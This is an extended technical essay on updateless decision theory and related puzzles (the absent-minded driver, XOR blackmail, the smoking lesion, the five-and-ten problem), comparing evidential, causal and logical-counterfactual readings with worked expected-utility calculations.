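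His correspondent thought that UDT1 should handle the game with instructions too, unless obeying made the other player less likely to obey. For an agent that conditions, that exception covers only one extreme case. Let c be the probability that the other player obeys given that this one does, and r the probability that the other player obeys given that this one doesn't. Obeying is worth 100 + 400c, which is at least 100, and disobeying is worth 100r, which is at most 100, so obeying is better unless c is 0 and r is 1. Slepnev conceded that the difference between the theories might become less clear once probabilities replace proofs, and said the only way to know was to formalise the mathematical intuition.

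Slepnev noted that a proof-based UDT1 agent still fails in Dai's problem if both copies prefer the same one of the two good outcomes, because "copy 1 returns A" doesn't prove any particular payment. Suppose that (A, B) pays 40 in total and (B, A) pays 20. If each copy assigns credence 0.25 to each pair of outputs, copy 1 values A at 20 and B at 10, and copy 2 values B at 20 and A at 10, so they choose (A, B). Uniform credences failed in the original problem only because A and B tied in value.

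Probabilities also make it harder for UDT1 to choose among equilibria. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the LessWrong wiki, describes a problem in which an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then asks for either $10 or $20. The experimenters simulate what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. According to the article, UDT1 may ask for $10, depending on its prior, whereas UDT1.1 always asks for $20.

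Suppose the agent treats its answers on heads and on tails as independent, and thinks it is 25% likely to ask for $20 on each. Asking for $10 is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and asking for $20 is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5. So it asks for $10 on both sides of the coin, as it expected. Any probability below one third gives the same result. McAllister's requirements don't exclude this behaviour, because asking for $10 is the best answer if the other run asks for $10. So although Slepnev's distinction is right about proof search, an agent that conditions on single outputs would need to condition on whole maps instead to choose the better equilibrium.

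### The absent-minded driver

UDT1 evaluates outputs using its original probabilities. Some agents that update on what they see, but also allow for uncertainty about where they are, behave much like UDT1. The standard test case is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A motorway has two exits that look the same, and a driver who reaches the second won't remember whether he has passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

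If he continues with probability p whenever he reaches an exit, his expected utility in advance is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best value of p is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. UDT chooses this value if an output can be a probability of continuing. Both exits produce the same input, so choosing an output here is the same as choosing a map.

A driver who updates must assign a probability to being at the first exit. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability of being in a situation is proportional to how often one expects to be in it. Under the relevant version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one keeps the probability of each complete history in which the observation occurs and divides it equally among the moments in that history when it occurs.

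Take first a driver who uses SIA with causal decision theory and already plans to continue with probability 2/3. He expects to reach the first exit once and the second 2/3 of the time, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 0.6. A causal driver treats his present choice as separate from what he does at the other exit:

- Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

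He has no reason to change his plan. An evidential driver with SSA reaches the same plan more directly. Given p, the history in which he leaves at the second exit has probability p(1 − p). It contains two moments at an exit, each with half of that probability and a utility of 4, so together they contribute 4p(1 − p). The history in which he drives past both exits contributes p² in the same way. His expected utility is therefore 4p(1 − p) + p², the same formula as when he planned in advance.

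The causal driver can also settle on a bad plan. Dai gave a version with payoffs of 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, so the best plan is clearly always to continue. A driver who plans always to leave is sure that he is at the first exit. If he continues now, he expects to leave at the second exit and get 0, so he leaves and gets 1. The evidential driver compares whole plans, so he always continues and gets 2.

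*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a different mistake that the causal assumption produces with the usual payoffs. A driver who plans always to leave thinks he could continue at this exit and leave at the next, for a utility of 4. He can't, because he will be in the same position at the next exit and will reason the same way.

A decision theory's recommendations depend on the probability rule paired with it. Vincent Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes a Sleeping Beauty game in which Left pays 5 if a fair coin lands heads and Right pays 2 at each of two wakings if it lands tails. Before the coin toss, the expected payoff is 2.5 for Left and 2 for Right. An evidential agent who gives tails probability 2/3 on waking, as SIA implies, values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she chooses Right. She counts the second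 waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the payoff, like the sleeper who accepts odds of four to one.

### Updating and coordinating across inputs

Jessica Taylor generalised the causal result in 2016. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* is about worlds in which an agent repeatedly receives an observation and acts, with no memory of earlier observations. Taylor proves that in such worlds a policy that is best in advance always passes the causal test with SIA probabilities. If the agent slightly changes how often it takes one action rather than another on a given observation, the effect on expected utility is proportional to the causal agent's estimate of the gain. So if the causal agent saw a gain, the policy would not have been the best. The converse is false, and the driver who always leaves is a counterexample.

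Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on her post, derived a similar result for EDT with SSA. The agent has a policy, sees an observation o, and considers replacing the policy's answer to o with an action a:

1. It finds the probability of each history containing o, given the altered policy, and divides it equally among the moments when o occurs.
2. It multiplies each share by the utility of the history and adds up. All the moments in a history have the same utility, so adding them undoes the division.
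3. The probability of seeing o at all is the same for every a, since what the agent does on seeing o can't affect whether it sees o in the first place. Histories without o also contribute the same amount for every a. Neither makes any difference to the ranking.

The agent therefore picks the answer to o that would have been best in advance, given its other answers.

In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates can agree with UDT if Omega predicts by running S on the input "heads". That input then occurs once whichever way the coin lands, in reality if it lands heads and in the simulation if it lands tails, so an evidential agent that sees "heads" assigns probability one half to each. It therefore values giving and refusing exactly as Dai's S does, and gives. But if Omega only inspects the code, nobody sees "heads" when the coin lands tails, so an agent that updates will refuse.

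Abram Demski summed up these results in 2019 as "CDT+SIA = EDT+SSA = UDT1.0", or CDT=EDT=UDT for short. Dai objected that the three differ in their ability to coordinate, and proposed the ordering "UDT1.0 > EDT+SSA > CDT+SIA". CDT with SIA can't coordinate even agents who make the same observation. EDT with SSA can, but it can't coordinate agents who make different observations. UDT1 probably can, although some of those cases seem to need UDT1.1. Demski added a correction to his post.

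The game-theoretic literature supports part of this. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA approve exactly the same strategies when no player meets the same situation twice. In the numbered-copies problem, each number occurs only once, so EDT with SSA has no advantage. Both theories approve of (A, B) and (B, A), and neither determines which of the two the copies should choose. If the copies start from the policy (A, A) and each revises its own answer, both copies switch to B.

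Dai had already told Oesterheld that two features of Oesterheld's evidential rule caused the trouble. The rule gives probability zero to histories that don't contain the current observation, and it assumes that the agent's answers to other observations stay the same. Dai called the first feature useless at best and an obstacle to coordination at worst. He thought that if Oesterheld removed it and let the agent form realistic beliefs about its other answers, the result would be close to UDT1. This is further evidence that Dai saw UDT1 as evidential reasoning without the update.

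An agent that updates and allows for realistic correlations can do worse than one that does neither. Oesterheld acknowledged that his result fails once an agent takes its answer to one observation as evidence about its answer to another, and credited the point to Conitzer. Conitzer's example can be set up with a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3. On heads, an experimenter wakes a sleeper once, in a white or a grey room with equal probability. On tails, he wakes her once in each room, and she doesn't remember the other waking. Left pays 3 on heads, and Right pays 2 at each waking on tails. Before the coin toss, always choosing Left has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 3 = 2, and always choosing Right has an expected payoff of 1/3 × 2 × 2 ≈ 1.33.

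In the white room, she rules out the case where the coin landed heads and she woke in the grey room. Heads and tails are now equally likely. If she is sure that she makes the same choice in both rooms, Left is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 and Right is worth ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, so she chooses Right. She does the same in the grey room. A UDT1 agent with the same certainty doesn't rule out that case, so it values Left at 2 and Right at 1.33, and chooses Left. Oesterheld doubted that EDT could coordinate well across observations at all. An agent can prefer different policies after different observations, so he thought it needed to choose in advance to have consistent preferences over whole policies.

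### What the change means for the three readings

Evaluating whole maps removes a problem that only the evidential reading has. Suppose that returning A earns $1 on input 1 and $10 on input 2, returning B earns nothing, and the agent receives the total from both inputs. A is the right answer to both. But suppose the agent thinks it 90% likely that its two answers will differ, with no idea which will be A. Conditional on S(1) = A, it expects 1 + 0.1 × 10 = $2, and conditional on S(1) = B, it expects 0.9 × 10 = $9. A UDT1 agent that conditions therefore returns B on input 1, because doing so is evidence that it returns A on input 2. It does return A on input 2, and ends up with $10 instead of $11. An agent that considers changing S(1) while holding S(2) fixed returns A on both inputs. With UDT1.1, the evidential agent does too, since the map with A on both inputs is worth $11 and no other map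 is worth more than $10.

Choosing a whole map helps the counterfactual reading too. A map specifies the answers to all inputs, so Schwarz's question about which other answers an agent should hold fixed doesn't arise within UDT1.1.

On the third reading, which leaves the module open, the move to whole input-output maps makes the form less informative. In UDT1, some modules could not be conditional distributions, as McAllister's repair showed. In UDT1.1, any module can be a conditional distribution, as in UDT1 with a single input, because exactly one statement of the form "S computes f" is true. This does not settle whether the agent's own beliefs have that form.

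Choosing a whole map therefore doesn't favour any of the readings. The wiki article presents UDT as evidential in both versions, and Dai's 2019 description of conditioning allowed the logical proposition to be about a policy. But supporters of FDT can make the same correction, for example by having the agent intervene on a node for the whole policy, upstream of each separate decision. If S is the only part of the world programs that depends on mathematics, conditioning and intervening give every map the same value, except for maps to which the evidential agent assigns probability zero. They can still disagree when "S computes f" is evidence about a mathematical fact that S does not control.

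## When a mathematical fact lies behind both output and outcome

Conditioning on S's output and intervening on it give the same probabilities when nothing influences the output. The evidential and counterfactual readings of UDT can therefore differ on a problem only if some fact influences S's output and also affects what the agent gets. Several well-known puzzles seem to contain such a fact, but in most of them the conflict disappears once the agent conditions on what S returns instead of on a physical act or an observation.

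### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein published XOR blackmail in 2015, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that a predictor can exploit EDT agents. "XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always honest and always right finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter states that either the house has no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000, or it has termites and she will not pay. The predictor sends it only if this statement is true. In his wiki entry on the puzzle, *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because people don't normally use "blackmail" for a case like this, where the predictor did not put the termites there.

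An EDT agent who receives the letter updates on it. If she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays, although paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. Better self-knowledge doesn't help, since she pays even if she already knows that she will.

Now let S be the agent's program and let the prior probability of termites be 1%. The agent evaluates what S returns on the input "letter" without first assuming that the letter has arrived:

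| | No termites (0.99) | Termites (0.01) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S returns "pay"** | letter arrives, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| **S returns "refuse"** | no letter, loses nothing | letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

S refuses. Its output determines which case the letter comes in, termites or no termites, but it isn't evidence about whether there are termites, so their probability is 1% in both rows. An FDT agent gets the same figures, because in its graph the output on "letter" affects the payment and whether the letter is sent, but no arrow connects it to the termites. A CDT agent also refuses, but for a worse reason. It thinks that if it had paid, the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, which would mean an infallible predictor had been wrong.

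Demski had thought for some time that XOR blackmail was the main effective argument against EDT, but in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* he points out that updateless EDT solves it too. XOR blackmail is an objection to conditioning on the letter, and neither reading of UDT does that. As in the counterfactual mugging, an evidential agent that updates using the self-sampling assumption can also refuse to pay, if the predictor works by running S on the letter.

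### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion, the standard EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion that causes cancer. To work out what an FDT agent does, Yudkowsky and Soares had to specify how the lesion affects the choice, so they made the agent's utility function depend on it. With the lesion, the agent values smoking at $1,000, and without it, at −$1. The agent can't tell which function it has, so it can't tell which of two decision programs it is running. The lesion determines which program controls the body, but it doesn't affect what either program returns.

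Let p be the probability that the agent has the lesion. The smoke-lover's program evaluates "smoke" by assuming that it returns "smoke" and keeping the probability of the lesion at p. Its output controls the body only if the lesion is present, so the expected value of smoking is higher by p × $1,000. If p is 0.1, the difference is $100.

Conditioning gives the same answer if the agent conditions on "the smoke-lover's program returns 'smoke'" instead of "I smoke". "I smoke" is evidence of the lesion, because the smoke-lover's program controls the bodies of people with the lesion and no one else's. The statement about the program is mathematical, so it has the same truth value whether or not the agent has the lesion. If the agent regards the distribution of lesions as independent of what the program returns, the probability of the lesion stays at p and smoking is again better by p × $1,000.

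In his post, Demski tries to repair the puzzle so that it does count against updateless EDT. He imagines equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1. Every robot values its own destruction at −100, and a hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers whether they smoke or not. A robot uses its utility function when it calculates, but its beliefs about the world don't include which function that is, and it can't inspect its source code. Each robot also acts at random with a small probability ε.

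Robots that aren't smoke-lovers smoke only by accident. If every smoke-lover smoked, smoking would be evidence that a robot was about to be destroyed, so smoke-lovers would stop. If smoke-lovers also smoked only by accident, smoking would be evidence of nothing, so they would start. A smoke-lover is indifferent when smoking raises its probability of being a smoke-lover by 0.1, because the expected loss of 0.1 × 100 cancels the 10 it gains. For small ε, a robot that abstains is about 50% likely to be a smoke-lover, so smoke-lovers are indifferent when a robot that smokes is about 60% likely to be one. They then smoke only 1.5 times as often as the other robots do by accident, and nearly all of them give up the 10 even though smoking doesn't cause their destruction. CDT smoke-lovers would all smoke. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because there is no useful earlier position in which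 the robot knows less.

This is a real failure of conditioning on an act, but Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed. They also differ from Dai's agent S in the respect that matters, because S has access to its own source code, which includes its utility function, and so would know which type it was. *Operationalizing FDT* calls the original puzzle "extremely confusing" and takes no position on whether an agent with reasonable beliefs could be in it.

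### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a case in which the agent bets on history. Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it. P is true if the way the world was in the past causes you to choose Bet 2. You must take one of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Bet 2** | win $1 | lose $10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so an agent that holds P fixed takes Bet 1. But if the past determines what you do, taking Bet 1 guarantees that P is false and you lose $1, while taking Bet 2 guarantees that P is true and you win $1, so an EDT agent takes Bet 2.

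Johannes Treutlein, who had been working on an updateless form of EDT with Caspar Oesterheld, discussed the case on a forum as a possible point of conflict with logical theories. He thought an agent using logical counterfactuals could still take Bet 2 if P were about yesterday, since its algorithm already existed then, but would presumably have no influence over P if P were about the birth of the universe. One participant replied that UDT takes Bet 2 whatever date P is about. The agent determines its own action, which is a consequence of the past, without having to change the past, just as a program determines its output without altering its code.

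That reply fits both readings of UDT. Suppose the world program starts from an initial state and eventually runs S. If we condition on "S returns 'Bet 2'", P follows from the program's run. P also follows if we intervene on S's output and recompute what depends on it. Treutlein accepted that P could be treated as a program that refers to the agent's decision algorithm, and then wondered whether this kind of reasoning would still differ from the evidential kind.

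In the same discussion, Treutlein wrote that if one sets aside updatelessness, or assumes that EDT always had the chance to commit itself beforehand, he hadn't been able to find any formally specified problem on which EDT and UDT diverge. He reported only a failed search, and he was comparing EDT with a version of UDT that his correspondent had formalised with proofs. But it is useful evidence, because he was looking for a conflict and knew the standard puzzles. Physical causes can determine which program a body runs. In another of his cases, a device replaces the agent's algorithm with a different one if it detects cosmic rays. But no ray, gene or lesion can change what S returns on a given input. This suggests that a problem on which EDT and UDT diverge would need a mathematical fact behind both S's output and the outcome.

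### A mathematical common cause

We can build such a case from the materials of Newcomb's problem. Let B be the result of a long computation that nobody has carried out, either 0 or 1. The world program runs this computation, and the agent loses $1,000,000 if B is 1. The agent is also offered $1,000, and S must return "take" or "leave". S never affects B. However, S uses numbers from the same computation when it estimates how good its options are, and anyone who reads the code can see that these numbers tilt S toward "take" when B is 1. The agent has read S and the world program but has not run the computation, and its credences are:

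| | B is 0 | B is 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S returns "leave"** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **S returns "take"** | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

An agent that conditions gives B = 1 a probability of 0.1 if S leaves the money and 0.9 if S takes it:

- EU("leave") = 0.1 × (−1,000,000) = −100,000
- EU("take") = 0.9 × (−1,000,000) + 1,000 = −899,000

An agent that intervenes cuts the arrow from B to S's output, so B keeps its probability of 0.5 under both options:

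- EU("leave") = 0.5 × (−1,000,000) = −500,000
- EU("take") = 0.5 × (−1,000,000) + 1,000 = −499,000

The evidential agent leaves the $1,000 and the counterfactual agent takes it. With these stakes, the two disagree whenever taking the money raises the probability that B is 1 by more than 0.001.

This table has the same numbers as the earlier one for Newcomb's problem, with "B is 0" in place of "Q returns 'one box'". Gibbard and Harper noticed the same similarity between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and here it recurs with mathematical facts. An agent that uses only the joint probabilities must refuse the $1,000 in both problems or in neither. An agent that uses a graph can treat them differently, because Q's prediction depends on S, whereas B does not.

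Kosoy's 2014 rule also counts the correlation. If a short proof shows that S returns "take" exactly when B is 1, the rule assigns probability 1 to B = 1 given "take", whether the proof works because B influences S or because S influences B. Evaluating whole input-output maps doesn't remove the problem, since B can influence S's entire map as easily as one of its answers.

One can object to the credences, much as Yudkowsky and Soares object to those in the smoking lesion. Suppose the agent conditions, sees that "leave" is better by $799,000, and leaves. If its reasoning would have come out the same way with B equal to 1, then S's output doesn't vary with B, and the credence of 0.45 that S takes the money while B is 1 was a mistake. For the credences to be reasonable, the numbers from the computation must be able to change what S does even after S has taken the correlation into account. That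 could happen in an agent whose estimates are rough, but it is harder to arrange in one that calculates the sums exactly from fixed credences.

### What knowing the code leaves unknown

Knowing its own program protects an evidential agent from misleading physical evidence, as in the cat parasite case. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about a gene for smoking in a 2009 forum post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. He added that the theory, as he had formulated it, doesn't cover an agent that can't observe its own utility function.

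A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* generalized this kind of argument. If an agent knows its internal state just before it starts computing its decision, it knows everything with an arrow to that decision in the causal graph. Cutting those arrows would then make no difference, so updateless CDT and updateless EDT would be the same theory. Another participant replied that this was plausible but not obvious, because we don't have a good idea of what causal graphs look like under logical uncertainty.

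An argument in Yudkowsky's 2009 post shows where the conclusion can fail. Suppose that someone copies a letter, seals the copies in two envelopes, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. Opening the Venus envelope tells us what is in the Mars one, unless we read the letter before it was copied, in which case we learn nothing from either. Now suppose that the envelopes are two calculators, both set to work out 123 × 456. Even if we examine every part of both machines before they leave Earth, seeing 56,088 on the Venus calculator tells us what the Mars calculator will show, provided we haven't done the multiplication ourselves. Our uncertainty about the two displays is still correlated when we know everything about their physical common cause, so Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs another node for the result of the abstract calculation.

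He used the argument to show that an agent's act and Omega's prediction must share a parent, the output of the agent's decision computation. The argument applies equally to that output's own ancestors. An agent can know every line of S and of the world program, and see that both rely on the same computation B, without knowing what B returns. Its uncertainty about S's output is then correlated with its uncertainty about B, as with the calculators. So an agent that knows its own code can still face the common-cause problem, at least until it computes B.

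In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the agent infers nothing about B because the theory's surgery also cuts logical parents. The agent conditions on the initial state of its computation and makes no further inferences about anything upstream, physical or logical, so it can take the $1,000 without losing anything. The evidential reading of UDT has no such rule, and Dai had defended the inferences that the rule would block.

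### Logical XOR blackmail

An agent whose credences come from a proof can't dismiss them as easily as it could dismiss rough guesses about its own behaviour. *Operationalizing FDT* describes such a case. Early in life, before you have heard of updatelessness, you find a proof that you will either die soon or light $10 on fire, but not both. You also find that burning the money has no logical influence on whether you die. Should you burn it?

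Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that you will burn the $10. Since you will either burn it or die soon, but not both, you must think there is a 60% chance that you will die soon. Conditional on burning the money, you live, and conditional on keeping it, you die, so an agent that conditions burns it. An agent that intervenes holds the probability of death at 60% for both options and keeps the $10. It can then work out from the proof that it will die soon.

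Not updating on observations protected the evidential agent in the letter case, but it doesn't here. The letter was an input, and UDT evaluates its outputs from a state in which the letter may not have come. But the link between burning and living is a theorem, and the agent uses theorems to evaluate its outputs. The author suggests several responses.

One reply is to reject the case as impossible. In ordinary XOR blackmail, the agent learns of the link from a trustworthy predictor, but the author's rule that EDT and FDT agents should never update on observations rules this out. It is then hard to see how an agent could deduce the link by logic alone unless burning the money did influence its death. The shared computation described above might explain it. If S's output and the agent's death both follow from B, a proof could connect them without any influence from S. But an S that follows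 B regardless of its own reasoning is hardly choosing. The author adds in a footnote that one might refuse to dismiss the case even if it is logically impossible, because our judgement of what is correct shouldn't depend on whether a conceivable situation can occur.

Someone with strong evidential intuitions might simply burn the money. Someone with causal intuitions might keep it because burning it doesn't prevent the death.

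The remaining response is to keep the money because, before finding the proof, one would have wanted to commit to keeping it. The reasoning is the same as for the letter. Suppose death counts as a loss of $1,000,000 and has a prior probability of 1%, whatever the agent's policy. Suppose also that the agent finds the proof exactly when its response to finding it would make the proof's conclusion true, and that it never burns money without finding the proof. If its policy is to burn $10 on finding the proof, it finds the proof only when it is not about to die, and its expected loss is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,009.90. If its policy is to keep the money, it finds the proof only when it is about to die, and its expected loss is $10,000. Agents that burn the money don't live longer on average, because they find the proof only when they were going to live anyway.

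From this earlier standpoint, conditioning and intervention agree again, so an evidential agent can keep the $10 without giving up conditioning. But it must evaluate its policies using probabilities from before it found the proof, which people in this literature call being logically updateless. UDT as Dai described it ignores the input when it sets its probabilities, but he never said how much mathematics those probabilities should already include. In the case of B, going back to an earlier state may not help at all, because an agent that knows even less about the computation can still know that S and the world program both use it.

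The author holds that a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason, and is unsure whether the right reason here is evidential or causal. A reader objected that the post then uses a different method, testing theories by whether their verdicts on particular cases seem right. The reader thought it would be better to ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences in the sense one cares about. The two readings of UDT imply incompatible answers to that question.

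### Evidence or news

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent keeps every correlation between its action and the world, even where no mechanism maintains it. They call this "managing the news," a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. Applied to B, the objection is that S's output can't change the result of a computation that S merely uses. Leaving the money gives the agent better news about B, but whatever B is, the agent ends up $1,000 poorer than if it had taken the money.

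A defender of conditioning can reply that S's output and B are both results of computations, and neither could have been different. Holding B fixed while varying S's output treats one mathematical fact as settled and the other as open, though the agent is uncertain about both. The agent's credences already reflect everything it knows about how the two are connected, including whatever it has learned from reading the code. On this view, evidence about B from S's output is no worse than evidence from a calculator. The defender will add that in Newcomb's problem, nobody objects to treating S's output as evidence about Q's, though Q's output is also a fixed mathematical fact.

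Supporters of counterfactuals reply to the last point that Q analyses S, so a change in S would carry over to Q, whereas S uses B, so a change in S would leave B alone. But the direction of dependence is not always easy to read from the code. One forum commenter argued that no rule for logical counterfactuals can be independent of the agent, because what counts as upstream depends on whose choice is being considered.

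Another proposal, which its supporters call a law of logical causality, would remove the disagreement by redrawing the graph. It requires an agent to treat an event as downstream of its action whenever learning of the event would change its probability for that action. B would then count as downstream of S's output, and the intervening agent would also leave the $1,000. In XOR blackmail, a causal agent that reasons this way after reading the predictor's letter pays.

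Cutting the arrow has a cost in a case with the same structure. Suppose that S plays a prisoner's dilemma against T, a program from another team. Neither program analyses the other, but both rely on the same subroutine to assess arguments, and the agent thinks it 90% likely that they will return the same answer. As in the earlier example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Let S and T each be 50% likely to cooperate. Then:

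| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition on S's output** | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| **Intervene on S's output** | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0 |

Two agents that condition will both cooperate and get 2 each, while two that intervene will both defect and get 1 each. The shared mathematical fact is a common cause, as B was, but here it seems that a sensible agent should rely on the correlation, which looked like a distraction in the case of the $1,000. Dai had this kind of situation in mind when he said he wanted to use his own hypothetical choice to infer what a very similar agent would do.

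An FDT agent could cooperate with T by intervening further upstream, on the subroutine that both programs use. It would then need a reason to count that subroutine, but not the computation of B, which S also uses, as part of its decision. *Operationalizing FDT* raises the same difficulty about the smoking lesion, where the answer depends on which part of its algorithm an agent identifies with.

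## When the agent can work out its own output

An agent can condition only on outputs that it gives a probability above zero. But S's code determines a single output for each input, and an agent that reasons about the code long enough may discover that output. Conditioning on any other output then means dividing zero by zero.

S can't discover its output by running itself, because the copy would have to run another copy, and so on without end. But it may find a shorter argument. Suppose S must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. Before choosing, it may notice that its code always picks the larger sum and conclude that it will take the $10. The conditional value of taking the $5 is then undefined, so S has nothing to compare with the $10.

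Soares and Fallenstein raise this problem against any evidential rule in a deterministic world, and again for the version of UDT that Dai preferred, which conditions on the agent's algorithm returning a given policy. They ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic program returned something other than what it does return, and how the failure would affect other programs. They are not sure these questions have meaningful answers.

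Only conditioning has the division by zero problem, since neither FDT nor McAllister's form divides by the probability of an output. But anyone who wants logical counterfactuals also has to answer the questions about broken laws of logic, because such theories normally involve supposing a mathematical falsehood. A defender of conditioning can try to avoid the division by zero by limiting how far the agent reasons, as Kosoy did in 2014, or by making the agent's output hard to predict.

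### Acting at random with a small probability

The usual way to keep an output unpredictable is exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability ε. No action then has probability zero, so every conditional expectation exists. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of remedy unsatisfactory. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a bad option and takes the best one only if cosmic rays have damaged it. Given that it takes the best option, it is damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. If the options are the $5 and $10 bills and a reset costs $20, taking the $10 has a conditional value of −$10. The agent therefore takes the $5, and its estimates are correct because only damaged agents take the $10.

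An agent that conditions on "S returns 'take $10'" avoids this version of the problem, as it avoids the cosmic-ray case that Yudkowsky and Soares use. But exploration reintroduces the problem. To give S's unlikely outputs a positive probability, exploration has to be part of S, for example as a clause that picks an output at random whenever some hard-to-compute digit is 0. If S would otherwise take the $5, it returns "take $10" only when the clause picks it. An agent that conditions on this output therefore learns what happens when the clause picks it, not what would happen if S took the $10 because it was worth more.

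With two bills on a table, there is no difference. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a case where there is one. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off. Suppose the job is worth $50,000 and a theft adds $1,000. An honest agent that steals only when exploring finds that it gets $51,000 when it steals and $50,000 when it doesn't. If it concludes that it should steal as a rule, the interviewer will see this in its code and won't hire it.

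Rarer exploration means fewer bad random actions but worse estimates. *Musings on Exploration* points out that conditioning divides by the probability of the condition, so it magnifies any error in the original estimate. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 when the agent conditions on an output with probability 0.5, and 0.1 when the output has probability 0.01.

Counterfactual theories avoid these difficulties only if someone supplies the counterfactuals. An agent that must learn from experience what its untaken actions would lead to can also learn only from its random actions. *Embedded Agency* concludes that an agent isn't guaranteed to learn realistic counterfactuals without exploration, and that it still gets some cases wrong with exploration.

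### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that searches for proofs doesn't divide by probabilities, so it avoids the undefined results of conditioning on a false statement. But it has a similar problem, because in logic a false statement implies everything.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent again chooses between the two bills, and the universe is a program that returns the amount taken. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent that searches for proofs about the result of each choice. A simplified version of this agent looks for a proof of the following sentence, G: "If the agent takes $5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent takes $10, the universe returns 0." If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

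One would expect the search to fail, because the second half of G looks false. But a long enough search succeeds, because of Löb's theorem. The theorem concerns formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if G has a proof, then G is true", it can prove G. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that G has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds it, so the agent takes the $5.
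3. The universe returns 5, which makes the first half of G true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of G has a false premise and is also true.
5. Therefore, if G has a proof, G is true.
6. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 5, so by Löb's theorem it proves G.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, and that conditional is true only because the agent rejects the $10. People call this a "spurious proof". Slepnev's argument about winning theorems doesn't help here, because the problem comes from the theorem about the rejected option.

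The reasoning looks circular, and a forum poster who set it out step by step in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* doubted that it was valid, but Löb's theorem permits the circularity. A version of the theorem also holds for systems with limited memory and speed, as Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Critch used it to show that programs that write proofs about each other can both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

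The agent doesn't equally prove that taking the $5 brings nothing, because its code acts on a proof that favours the $5 and treats the $10 as a default. An agent that instead looks for any proofs about the two options, shortest first, may do better. It quickly proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10, and takes the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too. If a programmer replaces the universe with one that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the proofs of the actual payoffs get longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first. A little uncertainty doesn't help much, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

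Soares and Fallenstein show that the same fault arises when proof search evaluates a program that makes no choice. The outputs "High", "Med" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and the program always returns "Low". It is provable that the program doesn't return "Med", so "it returns 'Med'" implies that the outcome is 3. The search may therefore recommend "Med" as the best policy.

Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle guards against such proofs by returning any output that it can prove it won't return, which is now known as the "chicken rule". A probabilistic agent can use a similar rule and take any action to which it gives probability zero. Exploration is loosely related to the chicken rule, since both keep the agent from being sure what it will do.

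### What a logical inductor learns about untaken actions

*Logical Induction* describes a kind of algorithm, called a logical inductor, that works like a betting market. A theorem prover settles more statements each day, and simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a given statement is true. The inductor's probabilities are the contract prices, which it sets so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The conditional probability of E given A is the price of "E and A" divided by the price of "A". Traders can bet on conditional probabilities directly with contracts that become void if A turns out false.

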